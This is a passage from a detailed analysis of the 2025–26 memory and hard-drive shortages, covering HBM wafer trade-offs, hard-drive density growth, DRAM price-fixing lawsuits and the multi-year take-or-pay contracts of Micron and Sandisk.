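| Share of wafers used for HBM | Ordinary DRAM | Total output at 3 to 1 | Total output at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
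| 20% | 80 | 86.7 | 85 |
| 30% | 70 | 80 | 77.5 |

Moving a tenth of the wafers to HBM therefore removes 10 units of ordinary DRAM and adds only 3.3 units of HBM. A higher ratio reduces supply even if the maker sells no more HBM than before. With 20% of its wafers in HBM at 3 to 1, the maker produces 6.7 units of HBM. At 4 to 1, it needs 26.7% of its wafers to produce the same amount. Its output of ordinary DRAM then falls from 80 units to 73.3, a drop of 8%.

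If the maker instead moved wafers back, cutting HBM from 20% of its wafers to 10%, it would have 12.5% more ordinary DRAM to sell. That would be enough to close the 10% gap Wu had estimated, but would halve the supply of HBM to companies making AI processors.

Memory makers originally chose to move toward HBM for commercial reasons. Sebastien Naji of the investment bank William Blair explains in *Total Recall* that HBM brought in more revenue and profit per wafer. At a ratio of 3 to 1, a wafer yields a third as many bits of HBM as of standard DRAM, so HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. For a while, customers paid more than that.

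HBM's margin advantage over ordinary DRAM disappeared in 2026 because ordinary DRAM prices rose so quickly. In the quarter to November 2025, Micron had a gross margin of 66% in its cloud memory business, which includes HBM, and 54% in its business with phone and computer makers. One quarter later the figures were 74% and 79%. But Micron had already agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply of HBM, so it couldn't easily have moved those wafers back to ordinary memory, even though that might have earned it more. In the autumn, 鲍 reported that HBM prices for 2027 were rising sharply and narrowing the gap in margins with ordinary DRAM.

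### Choice and physical limits in three periods

Makers passed up investment in 2023 and 2024 more by choice than because of physical limits. If a maker had started a fab on a prepared site in early 2023 and built it as quickly as Micron plans to build its second Idaho fab, it would have produced its first wafers in late 2025 and could have been selling in quantity during 2026. Building was very unattractive during the slump, and makers held back because they had too many chips rather than because they couldn't find builders. Micron's New York fab is a partial exception, because the environmental review would have delayed it even if the company had wanted to start sooner.

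Physical limits explain most of the DRAM shortfall in 2026. No building begun after prices rose sharply in late 2025 could have opened in 2026, and the quicker methods added only a few percent to the supply Micron had already expected. In November 2026, Kota Nosaka, the president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, put deliveries at about 50% of the DRAM that customers requested. Over-ordering probably exaggerates the gap, but a gap clearly remained after a year of record profits.

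The makers still had some choices that year. They decided how much cleanroom space to take from NAND, and had decided how much HBM to promise before the year began. These decisions affected which customers ran short at least as much as total supply.

Physical limits set the earliest opening date for factories approved in 2026 to open in 2028 or later, but the makers chose how many to build. A maker can start a second fab before finishing the first. Yangtze Memory was building three at once, which Ramkumar and colleagues reported would more than double its capacity by the end of 2027. Like CXMT, it probably worries less about a glut than its foreign rivals do. There wouldn't have been enough skilled workers and equipment for every maker to do the same at once, but that doesn't prove that each was building as many fabs as it could.

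On Micron's December 2025 call, analysts asked why the company wasn't adding cleanrooms more aggressively. According to a Chinese-language summary, *美光科技 (MU) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, managers answered that cleanrooms take time to build, but they also planned to grow supply only in line with demand. Ramkumar and colleagues put more weight on caution and described the makers' spending on new plants in June 2026 as "relatively conservative" despite Micron's gross margin of 80%.

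By October, Samsung and SK Hynix were spending more but expected shortages to last for years, because increasingly complex manufacturing limited how quickly new capacity could start up (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). Micron's forecast showed no end in sight to the shortage, even counting all the DRAM cleanrooms the industry was planning. If Micron's managers fully believed that forecast, fear of a glut was no longer a good reason to plan so few. Either they couldn't start more projects, or they didn't trust the forecast enough to risk another $20 billion on it.

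TrendForce reported in January that Micron intended to open its first New York fab in 2030, the second in 2033 and the fourth in 2045. Permitting and construction can explain the wait until 2030, but Micron chose the 15-year gap between the first and fourth fabs based on how much memory it expects to sell.

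## Why did hard-drive makers avoid building many more drives?

Hard-drive makers could increase supply by putting more data on each disk, without waiting years for new buildings. In Seagate's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Dave Mosley said the company had kept its number of drives flat since the last downcycle. Yet it shipped 34% more storage that quarter than a year earlier.

### How a drive holds more data

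A large nearline drive has ten or eleven disks, with a recording head for each side of each disk. Manufacturers can increase a drive's capacity without adding disks or heads by raising areal density, the number of bits that fit on a given area of disk surface. The denser drive costs about the same to make. Companies therefore report their output in exabytes shipped, the combined capacity of all the drives they sold in a period.

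The magnetic coating on a disk consists of tiny grains, and a bit is a small group of grains magnetized in the same direction. Fitting in more bits requires smaller grains, but very small grains can flip at ordinary temperatures and lose the data. A coating of iron and platinum prevents this because its grains hold their direction much more firmly. Unfortunately, they hold it so firmly that an ordinary recording head can't write to them. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) solves this by heating each spot for an instant:

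1. A tiny laser on the recording head shines as the head flies a few nanometres above the spinning disk.
2. A metal antenna concentrates the light on a spot tens of nanometres wide, much smaller than a lens could manage.
3. The spot heats up to more than 400°C, and its grains lose most of their resistance to changing direction.
4. The head's electromagnet sets their direction, which records the bit.
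5. The spot cools in about a nanosecond, and the grains hold their new direction firmly again.

Seagate's first widely sold HAMR drives store about 3 terabytes per disk, or 30 terabytes in a ten-disk drive. In March 2026, Seagate began shipping a second generation with up to 44 terabytes per drive. It plans to send customers a 50-terabyte drive for testing in late 2027 and expects to reach 10 terabytes per disk in the early 2030s.

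Western Digital reached 40 terabytes without HAMR by refining the older recording method with an electric current that makes writing more precise. 鲍 reports that the company expected to begin shipping its own HAMR drives in volume in the first half of 2027.

### How exabytes grow while the number of drives stays flat

A hard-drive maker can ship more storage without making more drives if each drive holds more. Suppose a company ships 10 million drives a year with an average capacity of 20 terabytes, or 200 exabytes in total. If it ships the same number the next year but they average 25 terabytes, the total rises 25% to 250 exabytes. Three years of growth at that rate would nearly double the original total.

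More generally,

exabytes = drives × disks per drive × terabytes per disk ÷ 1,000,000

A company can make many more disks without making more drives. Seagate's finance chief, Gianluca Romano, estimated that the company used 15–20% more disks and heads in the year to June 2026, with no increase in drives. It was replacing small drives with nearline models that have up to ten disks. Its exabyte shipments were growing by about 30% a year, so terabytes per disk rose by only about 8–13% (1.30 ÷ 1.20 and 1.30 ÷ 1.15). More than half the growth in exabytes therefore came from making more disks, although Mosley and Romano usually emphasized density.

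Seagate's January figures fit this explanation. In the quarter to December 2025, the exabytes it shipped to data centres grew 31%, while the average capacity of its nearline drives grew 22% to almost 23 terabytes. This implies that it shipped about 7% more nearline drives, presumably offset by fewer drives of other kinds. That substitution can't continue forever, because eventually nearly every drive will have ten disks.

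More of the growth will then have to come from density, and each extra terabyte per disk adds a smaller percentage. Going from 3 to 4 terabytes is a 33% gain, but going from 5 to 6 is only 20%. To grow 25% a year from density alone, a company would have to go from 4 to 5 terabytes per disk in 12 months and from 5 to 6 in 10, but Seagate's second and third generations are almost two years apart.

Its target of mid-20s percent growth is still realistic for a while, because most customers aren't yet buying its largest drives. At 25% a year, average drive capacity would rise from 23 to 44 terabytes in about three years, by late 2028. After that, growth at the same rate would depend on drives of 50 terabytes or more arriving on time and in large numbers.

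### Prices, profits and contracts

In January, Mosley told analysts that prices per terabyte might be flat or rise slightly as contracts came up for renewal, but they rose much faster. The table gives results for both companies, with revenue per terabyte calculated from total revenue and exabytes shipped.

| Company and quarter | Exabytes shipped | Revenue | Revenue per terabyte | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
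| Seagate, to December 2025 | 190 | $2.83 billion | $14.90 | 42.2% |
| Seagate, to June 2026 | 218 | $3.6 billion | $16.50 | 52.7% |
| Seagate, to September 2026 | 220 | $4.23 billion | $19.20 | Above 57% |
| Western Digital, to September 2025 | About 203 | $2.8 billion | $13.80 | 43.9% |
| Western Digital, to September 2026 | 248 | $4.38 billion | $17.70 | 58.1% |

Seagate's shipments grew by only 1% between the June and September quarters, so higher revenue per terabyte accounted for nearly all of its 17% revenue growth. Some of the increase covered more expensive components from outside suppliers, but the rise in gross margin shows that most of it didn't. In August, Western Digital acknowledged that its shipment growth had slowed, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *WD points to HAMR ramp and long-term contracts as pricing power builds*. In October, its chief executive, Irving Tan, said the September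 quarter was the low point for exabyte growth and that he expected growth to speed up.

Higher prices have made Seagate more profitable than in its previous heyday. It made a profit of $3.12 billion on revenue of $12.2 billion in the year to June 2026, compared with $2.9 billion on $14.9 billion in 2012 (Mellor, 2026, *Seagate HAMRing customers*).

Both companies also sold their output much further ahead. In January Seagate had purchase orders that set prices and volumes for the rest of 2026, and it had agreed on volumes but not prices for 2027. By July it had contracts with prices for all of 2027 and had allocated most of its nearline exabytes "into calendar 2028". The headline of *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (Shilov, 2026) described most of its drives as sold out through 2028, a stronger claim than Seagate's. 鲍 reported that by late October agreements allocated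 the vast majority of Seagate's nearline supply to 2028, and that some cloud customers had agreements reaching 2030.

Western Digital said in October that it had good visibility of demand from its seven largest customers until 2030 or 2031. Visibility can include customers' forecasts as well as binding orders, so the company hadn't necessarily sold five years of output. Still, customers wanted more than they had under contract, and Mosley said they usually paid above the contract price when Seagate managed to make extra exabytes.

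### Heads, disks and customer tests

Neither company could have built many more large drives right away to meet that demand. Each additional ten-disk drive needs 20 heads, and Seagate's head and disk factories were already under strain. Seagate makes heads on wafers, like chips, and has to start those wafers three or four quarters before it delivers the drives. Newer heads and disks also take longer to make because they pass through some machines several times. Switching to a new generation also interrupts production, and more of the parts are faulty at first.

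Large customers then test each new model before they buy it in volume. By July 2026, all the major cloud companies had approved Seagate's 30-terabyte generation, but only the two largest were taking the 44-terabyte generation in quantity. Mosley said Seagate had deliberately slowed the newer drive's introduction, partly because of these tests. Western Digital expected to finish HAMR tests with two large cloud customers in the first quarter of 2027 and start them with two more in the first half of the year.

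These limits explain why supply couldn't jump within a few months, but not why the companies planned no extra drives for 2028. They had time to order more equipment and plenty of money to do so. In the September quarter, Western Digital generated $1.4 billion of free cash flow and returned $1.1 billion to shareholders. Seagate planned to spend 75% of its free cash flow on dividends and share buybacks from early 2027.

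Both companies increased their investment. Seagate's capital expenditure rose from $116 million in the December quarter to $187 million in the June quarter, or from about 4% of revenue to 5%. Seagate expected to stay between 4% and 6% the following year. Western Digital said its spending would be slightly above that range for two years. At Western Digital's September-quarter revenue, 6% would be about $263 million a quarter, more than three times what it spent a year earlier. The company planned to spend the money on heads, disks and factory automation, and Tan repeated that it would not add capacity to build more drives.

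### Why not make more drives as well?

The companies mainly argue that it's better to make drives denser than to make more of them. If a 40-terabyte drive costs as much to make as a 30-terabyte drive, each terabyte costs 25% less. The customer also needs fewer drives, and therefore less rack space and electricity, to store the same data. This is a good reason to put density first, but a weaker reason to rule out extra drives when customers want both denser drives and more of them.

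Fear of a glut is also a weaker reason for hard-drive makers than for memory makers, because depreciation isn't a large part of Seagate's costs, as Mosley said in January. The two companies had more to fear from lower prices on the drives they were already selling.

Their size makes this a serious concern. If Toshiba has about 11% of the market by capacity, the September-quarter shipments imply shares of about 47% for Western Digital and 42% for Seagate. If buyers take 0.5% more storage when the price falls by 1%, the rule for established producers, P × (1 − s ÷ e), implies that an extra terabyte would add only 6% of its price to Western Digital's revenue and 16% to Seagate's, but 78% to Toshiba's. Existing contracts would protect the larger companies only until they had to renegotiate prices. If buyers responded more strongly, extra drives would add more revenue for every company, though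 Toshiba would still gain the most.

### Could restraint push customers to flash?

Customers who can't get enough hard drives may buy solid-state drives instead, as some cloud companies were already doing in the winter of 2025–26. If supply and demand started in balance, but demand for nearline storage grew 35% a year and hard-drive supply grew 25%, the gap after three years would be about a fifth of demand. Buyers would have to store less data or use solid-state drives, and a company that redesigned its data centres around solid-state drives might not return to hard drives.

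Romano acknowledged in July that the gap between supply and demand had widened over the previous few quarters. Mosley told an analyst that density gains alone probably wouldn't meet demand in 2029, but he kept to the plan for flat drive numbers. That decision is hard to reconcile with the claim that density is all customers need, although it makes sense if Seagate aims to grow profitably without meeting every order.

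Hard-drive makers reply that flash costs far too much for storing data in bulk. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press put the cost of solid-state drives at about 20 times that of hard drives in October 2026. The flash shortage had inflated that ratio, but if flash prices halved and hard-drive prices rose by another 28%, as Western Digital's had over the past year, solid-state drives would still cost about eight times as much.

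Solid-state drives are faster than hard drives and take up less space, so purchase price isn't the only difference that matters. Raising a hard drive's capacity makes its speed disadvantage worse. If a hard drive reads 280 megabytes a second, reading all of a 44-terabyte drive takes about 44 hours, twice as long as a 22-terabyte drive. Western Digital was developing drives that can move more data at once, and customers were already testing samples.

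The companies' cost advantage was also improving more slowly. Seagate's cost per terabyte had been falling by about 15% a year, but by October the decline had slowed to a mid-single-digit percentage because outside components had become more expensive. Customers got none of that saving because prices per terabyte were rising. For now, the flash shortage limits customers' alternatives. A flash glut around 2028 would be a much harder test of the hard-drive makers' position, especially for data that customers use often.

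### Toshiba's expansion

Toshiba, the smallest of the three makers, chose to build more. It plans to spend about ¥60 billion ($380 million) on its plant in the Philippines and double its 2025 capacity for data-centre drives within fiscal 2027, according to Evertiq's *Toshiba to double HDD capacity for AI data centres* (2026). This is its first large investment in hard drives in about five years. It wants to raise its market share from just over 10% to 30%.

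Toshiba's whole project costs about a third of what Western Digital returned to shareholders in one quarter. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of expansion, because Toshiba buys heads and disks from outside suppliers, which may also have to invest. But it is strong evidence that the two larger companies could have afforded to build more drives.

Toshiba also has less choice about building more drives, because it is behind on density. *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company was still preparing to release 30-terabyte-class drives, with 65 and 100 terabytes planned for 2030 and beyond. Tan argued that a competitor unable to make its own heads and disks might need to sell more drives just to keep its share. Mosley said that adding meaningful capacity takes a lot of research and technology investment, and is far harder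 than installing a few machines. Both men had an interest in playing down a rival's expansion, but Toshiba's need for outside parts makes their doubts reasonable.

How much storage the project adds depends on whether Toshiba is doubling the number of drives it makes or their total capacity. Its new lines will make drives with 40% more capacity, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Megduplázza HDD-gyártását a Toshiba* (2026). If Toshiba doubles total capacity, it needs only about 43% more drives. If it doubles the number of drives and each holds 40% more, total capacity rises by 180%.

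Neither outcome would flood the market. Suppose Toshiba starts with 11% of the market and its rivals' shipments grow by 25% a year for two years. Doubling the exabytes it ships over those two years would raise Toshiba's share to about 14%, and an increase of 180% would raise it to about 18%. To reach 30%, it would have to ship more than five times as much as in 2025.

Toshiba's plans became public on 2 October 2026. Western Digital and Seagate reported their results later that month, and both again declined to increase the number of drives they make.

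## Did the makers hold back supply together?

Under US law, Western Digital and Seagate could each decide independently not to make more drives, but they could not agree with each other to hold back production. The three big DRAM makers are defending a lawsuit that accuses them of agreeing to hold back supply.

The makers would have had a motive to hold back supply together. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, both companies would be better off if they agreed not to build, although each would still be tempted to break the agreement.

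### When restraint becomes illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but not high prices or scarce supply. When a market has only a few sellers, each can watch the others and predict how they will respond, so all of them may build less without discussing it. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. Judge Jeffrey White of the federal court in Northern California explained in a 2020 order, published on FindLaw as *In re: Dynamic Random Access Memory*, that a company may even cut output first in the hope that its rivals will follow.

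White acknowledged that this can hurt customers as much as a cartel does. Courts allow it, he wrote, because they could stop it only by controlling prices. Even a judge who forbids agreements between companies can hardly order them to ignore each other.

Plaintiffs seldom have a witness to a secret agreement. Without one, they must show that the companies acted alike and also prove "plus factors", which are facts that are hard to explain unless the companies had agreed beforehand. One example is a move too risky for any sensible company to make without knowing that its rivals would do the same.

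Public remarks about discipline raise suspicion because a chief executive who tells investors that the company won't chase market share is also telling rivals that they can safely hold back. In a 1990 case about petroleum prices, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, thought that public announcements could be evidence of a conspiracy. Oil companies had testified that they announced price changes solely to inform competitors, hoping the competitors would follow. But managers would talk about capacity even without an agreement, because investors want to know about a company's factories.

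Leslie (2025), in *Antitrust’s Interdependence Paradox*, criticizes courts for discounting circumstantial evidence in the markets where price-fixing is easiest. Memory is such a market, with three dominant sellers and largely interchangeable products. But companies in such a market can also keep prices high without an agreement, so similar behaviour is weaker evidence that they colluded.

### The price-fixing case of 1999–2002

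DRAM makers have conspired before. Between 1999 and 2002, managers at several companies discussed the prices they would charge large computer makers such as Dell and Apple. Infineon pleaded guilty in 2004, Samsung and Hynix in 2005, and Elpida in 2006. TweakTown's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron are being sued* puts the fines at $731 million, and several executives went to prison. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating under the Justice Department's leniency programme. Buyers filed a class action in 2002 and settled it for $345 million in 2006, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices*.

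White later wrote that this history made another conspiracy more likely but could not establish one. The market had many more sellers during the earlier conspiracy, so sellers then had more need of an explicit agreement to keep prices up.

### The supply cuts of 2016–18

White was ruling on a class action that consumers had filed in 2018 against Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The plaintiffs said the price of a DRAM chip had fallen from $2.50 to $1.00 between 2014 and 2016. Samsung reduced supply in late 2015, but its rivals did not follow. It cut supply again in the third quarter of 2016, and the other two made cuts a quarter later.

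The plaintiffs alleged that the companies conspired to expand supply slowly rather than cut it, aiming for growth of 15–20% a year while demand grew by 20–25%. At the midpoints of those ranges, supply that started level with demand would be about 4% short after a year (1.175 ÷ 1.225 = 0.96). The plaintiffs said prices rose 350%.

They also relied on remarks to investors. Micron had said in 2016 that it would be "foolish to be the first ones to take capacity off". In 2017 it praised the balance between supply and demand and said it would last "as long as capital discipline is exercised".

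White dismissed the federal claims in 2019 and again in 2020. He accepted that the companies had cut supply at about the same time, but he found the other facts consistent with independent decisions:

- Samsung had already cut supply without its rivals, so it evidently did not need a promise from them first.
- Micron and SK Hynix waited to see what Samsung did. Companies with an agreement would presumably have moved together.
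- Managers were answering analysts' questions on earnings calls, and Micron's often admitted that they were guessing about competitors.
- All three companies sent staff to meetings of an industry standards body, but the plaintiffs could not say who had told what to whom.
- Prices fell after Samsung reached an agreement with Chinese antitrust investigators to moderate its increases. They would presumably have fallen whether or not Samsung was guilty.

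White also thought consolidation made the companies' change of behaviour less surprising, since the complaint counted eleven DRAM makers in 2012 and only three in 2018. This argument is less convincing because consolidation does not explain why the restraint began when it did. Micron had bought Elpida by 2013, yet Samsung kept fighting for market share until about 2015.

Three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously upheld the dismissal in March 2022, according to Micron's law firm, Simpson Thacher (2022). The court refused to reconsider in May, according to Samsung's law firm, O'Melveny (2022). These rulings did not clear the companies, because a judge considering a request to dismiss a case at this stage assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they plausibly suggest an agreement.

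### The 2026 lawsuit

Seventeen consumers and small businesses from five states sued the same three companies on 25 June 2026. Law360's *Major Chipmakers Sued For Price-Fixing Amid 'RAMpocalypse'* reports that they accuse the companies of worsening an AI-driven shortage. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the makers cut production from late 2022, moved capacity to HBM and then abandoned DDR4. They say prices rose 697% in 18 months while none of the three meaningfully expanded capacity for conventional DRAM.

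The plaintiffs describe the move to HBM as a pretext for making less ordinary memory, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026). James (2026), in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*, sees this claim as the main difference from earlier cases, which relied on production cuts. Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed* reports that the companies called the suit a "repackaged version" of the one the Ninth Circuit had rejected.

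On 14 November Judge Noël Wise, who sits in the same court as White, refused to dismiss it. The table compares how the two judges treated each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | White, on 2016–18 | Wise, on 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of production cuts | A one-quarter lag pointed away from an agreement | SK Hynix and Micron acted three weeks apart; Samsung's further delay of about 4½ months did not rule out parallel conduct |
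| Remarks to investors | Consistent with independent decisions | No more persuasive than in the earlier case |
| Industry meetings | Too vague to count | Not relied on |
| Having only three large sellers | Makes independent restraint more plausible too | Neutral |
| Costly or risky moves | Samsung had cut supply alone before | Several moves that "no reasonable firm would make without a prior agreement" |
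| Questions to customers | Not alleged | Strong support for a conspiracy |

Wise agreed with the companies that moving to HBM proved nothing by itself, because HBM was more profitable when the shift began. She was persuaded by the shift in combination with other decisions. All three companies signed long-term contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused such contracts to large buyers of ordinary DRAM. Micron closed Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand. Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new plants, and all three companies decided within the same quarter to stop making DDR4, which was still widely used.

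White had written that companies in such markets "watch each other like hawks". Judge Wise compared the DRAM makers to "hawks flying in formation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit against Micron, Samsung*. The companies had until 7 December to answer the complaint, and Wise scheduled the first case management conference for 12 January 2027.

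### How strong are the new allegations?

Most of the makers' conduct can plausibly be explained without an agreement. The case for collusion is weakest on the production cuts of 2022–23. Micron had its own reason to cut, because it had far too many unsold chips. Samsung kept production up at a heavy loss for months after its rivals had made cuts, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had agreed with them to reduce supply.

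The contracts are not strong evidence of coordination either. A company that expects prices to rise has good reason to refuse a long contract at today's price. A long contract makes more sense for HBM, because the maker commits wafers to a product that a particular customer has to approve. Smith noted that Samsung was unwilling to sell some of its memory even to its own device business, preferring outside corporate buyers. That looks more like pursuing the best customers than trying to limit supply to the whole market.

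Closing Crucial hurt people who buy memory for their own computers, but closing a brand doesn't reduce the number of chips a factory makes. Micron said it wanted to improve supply to larger customers. The delays in building plants are better evidence of coordination because they did reduce later supply. But weak demand and heavy losses gave each company its own reason to delay, and both Samsung and Micron were speeding up construction by the end of 2025. Physical limits then prevented a rapid increase in output.

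The DDR4 decisions are harder to assess. The companies said they feared Chinese competition. Wise did not accept this explanation because it was not in the complaint, but the companies can try to document it later. CXMT's growth makes the fear credible, though it doesn't fully explain why all three acted in the same quarter.

The plaintiffs' hardest allegation to explain is that all three makers adopted nearly identical questions for vetting customers in January 2026. The timing is less suspicious than Wise thought. Wise rejected the AI boom as an explanation because it had begun years earlier, but the acute shortage was only a few months old, and each maker had good reason to worry about duplicate orders. That doesn't explain why the questions were so similar. One company may have copied another's after seeing them through a shared customer, or the companies may have discussed them.

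### Did AI companies engineer the shortage?

Burch suspects the buyers rather than the makers. Her theory that OpenAI wanted to stop people from running AI on their own devices depends on those devices being able to compete with data centres. She reports that in 2025, models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best systems about 12 months after those systems' release. If expensive memory leads phone makers to cut a basic phone's memory from 8 gigabytes to 4, fewer customers will be able to run AI on their phones.

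This makes little sense as a business plan. OpenAI alone would pay for the surplus memory, while every competing cloud service would share the benefit. It would also drive up the price of memory, which it needs in enormous quantities. Burch herself calls "aggressive forward positioning" the most straightforward explanation, meaning that OpenAI was securing memory early for future data centres.

She also describes Korean companies putting working machines in warehouses when they upgraded, instead of selling them to cheaper manufacturers as large makers usually do. The companies feared US retaliation if the equipment went to buyers with links to China. This kept capacity idle, but it didn't require an agreement, since each company faced the same political risk.

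### What companies asked of Washington

The shortage also became a political issue. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China, partly because memory was in short supply. In June, Ramkumar and colleagues reported that President Trump could direct memory makers to set aside part of their output for consumer products. Executives and analysts thought such an order would be hard to enforce and might cause shortages elsewhere.

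Micron was lobbying for tighter restrictions on Chinese suppliers, while some large consumer-technology companies wanted looser ones, and Apple's Tim Cook said that "everything needs to be on the table". Whatever their merits for national security, stricter rules would help Micron by keeping competing chips away from American buyers. US antitrust law generally protects such lobbying, even when a company hopes to weaken its competitors.

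### Evidence that could settle the question

A conspiracy and an ordinary shortage would both produce high prices and record profits, but internal documents might help distinguish them. If managers expected to lose money by delaying a fab unless their rivals delayed too, and they confidently delayed it anyway, they would have to explain why they were so sure their rivals would do the same. If their records show poor expected returns or a lack of cleanroom space, independent caution becomes the better explanation.

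Emails and early drafts could show who wrote the questions for customers. If the makers had also shared the answers, that would be far more serious, because each would know how much memory every buyer needed and could more easily notice if another maker was secretly selling more than agreed.

A participant could also confess, since the Justice Department's leniency programme gives each member of a cartel a reason to report it before the others do. Micron has used the programme in the past.

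The plaintiffs are still far from winning. In a similar case over the price of text messages, four American phone companies failed to get the complaint dismissed in 2010. The companies won without a trial in 2015 because those plaintiffs had not found enough evidence of an agreement.

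## How did multi-year contracts change the decision to build?

At a UBS conference in early December 2025, Sandisk's chief executive, David Goeckeler, complained that buyers of flash memory committed for only three months at a time, while factories take years to build. According to Quartr's *Sandisk (SNDK) UBS’s 2025 Global Technology and AI Conference summary* (2025), Sandisk judged its investments by their returns over ten years. The company said future supply growth would depend on stronger customer commitments, and it had begun talks with a few large customers.

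When customers negotiate every quarter, the maker carries nearly all the risk of a new fab, because a customer can urge it to expand and then buy nothing once the fab opens. A longer contract moves some of that risk to the customer, who usually knows more about its own future needs. Goeckeler also had a commercial reason to bring up longer contracts, since a shortage is the best time for a supplier to ask for better terms.

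It wasn't obvious that customers would agree to multi-year contracts. *SanDisk FQ1-26 Results*, a post on a Motley Fool investors' forum, quotes Sandisk as saying it had "very little volume and price commitments" beyond one quarter. The writer doubted that the company would get take-or-pay contracts, which make the buyer pay for an agreed volume even if it doesn't take delivery. But by the end of April 2026, Sandisk had signed five multi-year agreements backed by "firm financial guarantees", according to MarketBeat (2026). In June, Micron announced 16 agreements with explicit take-or-pay terms.

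### How the contracts work

Micron has described its terms in the most detail. Nine of the 16 agreements it announced in June were with car-industry customers, and those generally run for three years. Its agreements with other customers generally run for five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030. The contracts set a volume for each year. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, told analysts that customers have no right to cancel, according to AllMind AI's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*.

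The largest agreements generally have a price band. Micron and the customer negotiate a price each quarter based on the market, but it can't go above a ceiling or below a floor. Suppose the ceiling is $100 and the floor is $60. If the market price is $130, the customer pays $100, and if it falls to $40, the customer still pays $60. A customer that has agreed to buy 1,000 units must also pay for all of them, even if it wants only 700.

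In the June agreements, Micron generally set the ceiling at the market price in the second quarter of 2026. A few smaller agreements have fixed prices or no band. Customers pay extra for newer products, such as later generations of HBM, so their bills can rise despite the ceiling.

Customers also provide cash deposits or letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay if the customer doesn't. The customer still pays for each delivery in full, and Micron returns the deposit on an agreed schedule, mostly in the second half of the contract. Until it returns the cash, Micron can spend it as it likes. If the customer fails to buy what it promised, Micron can deduct money from the deposit and pursue the customer for the rest of what it owes.

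In return, the customer gets protection against further price rises, an early say in what Micron develops, and a guaranteed supply, which money alone often couldn't secure. A cloud company planning a data centre for 2028 may care more about having the memory than about its exact price. Goeckeler told Reuters that customers were "prioritizing supply over price", as TrendForce reported.

Sandisk's model is broadly similar. Counterpoint Research describes multi-year agreements that cover allocation, pricing and financial guarantees. Sandisk's finance chief, Luis Visoso, said the company might mix fixed and variable prices across its customers so that it would do well in both rising and falling markets, according to MarketBeat. Guaranteed purchases are especially useful to Sandisk because it must pay half of its joint ventures' fixed costs even if it buys no wafers from them.

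### How much the companies signed

Micron had been discussing such contracts since at least December 2025. Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Micron’s Q4 Earnings Call* reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, called them "very different from prior LTAs" (long-term agreements) that month but gave no details. Micron announced the first five-year agreement in March. The later totals come from its June and September earnings calls, as given in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* and a Chinese translation published with 鲍's report.

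| | June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Minimum contracted revenue still to come | About $100 billion | About $150 billion |
| Deposits and other financial commitments | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Expected share of revenue to 2030 | About 25% | More than 35% |
| Latest end date | 2030 | 2031 |

For agreements that define a price, the contracted revenue is the minimum volume multiplied by the minimum price. S&P Global (2026) describes it as the minimum that Micron could legally enforce. Micron expects to receive much more, because the figure is calculated as if prices fell to the floor immediately and stayed there.

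Fortune reported in June that Micron had collected $18 billion in customer deposits, but its finance chief, Mark Murphy, said on the earnings call that only about $500 million had arrived by the end of May. He expected about $10 billion more over the following quarter. Micron's long-term liabilities under customer contracts then rose from $568 million to $12.9 billion by early September, according to Cailian Press, which suggests the cash was arriving as planned.

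Sandisk had about $93.9 billion under contract by August 2026. That was nearly eight years of revenue at the rate of its quarter to early January, but far fewer at that summer's prices, because flash had become much more expensive.

Samsung and SK Hynix were slower to sign. Early in 2026, TrendForce described both as hesitant to lock in long-term deals while supply was tight. A seller that expects prices to keep rising loses money by agreeing to a price ceiling too soon. By October, however, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reported that AI companies and cloud providers were increasingly signing three- to five-year agreements. The 70% is an upper figure, so the industry as a whole may have sold less.

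### A worked example

The $20 billion fab from the earlier example can sell $10 billion of memory a year at today's price, costs $3 billion a year to run and earns money for five years. It makes a profit of $15 billion if demand stays strong.

Now suppose a slump halves the market price and the company can sell only 80% of the output that customers haven't contracted to buy. (Micron's DRAM shipments fell by about a quarter early in the last slump.) Without contracts, the fab brings in $4 billion a year in a slump and loses $15 billion overall.

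Now suppose a customer agrees to buy half of the fab's output for all five years, at between 60% and 100% of today's price. The customer must pay at least $3 billion a year, or $15 billion in total. It provides a deposit of $3 billion, a fifth of that minimum, which is close to the ratio in Micron's agreements.

The last column gives the probability of a slump at which building and not building have the same average result.

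| Contract for half the output | Revenue per year in a slump | Result in a slump | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 billion | −$15 billion | 50% |
| Guaranteed volume at the market price | $4.5 billion | −$12.5 billion | 55% |
| Guaranteed volume and a price floor | $5 billion | −$10 billion | 60% |
| As above, but the customer defaults at once and the company keeps the deposit | $4 billion | −$12 billion | 56% |

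In a slump, the guaranteed volume and the price floor each save the company $2.5 billion. Together they cut its loss by a third, to $10 billion, so the fab is worth building even if the risk of a slump is somewhat higher. A contract for all the output would cut the loss to $5 billion.

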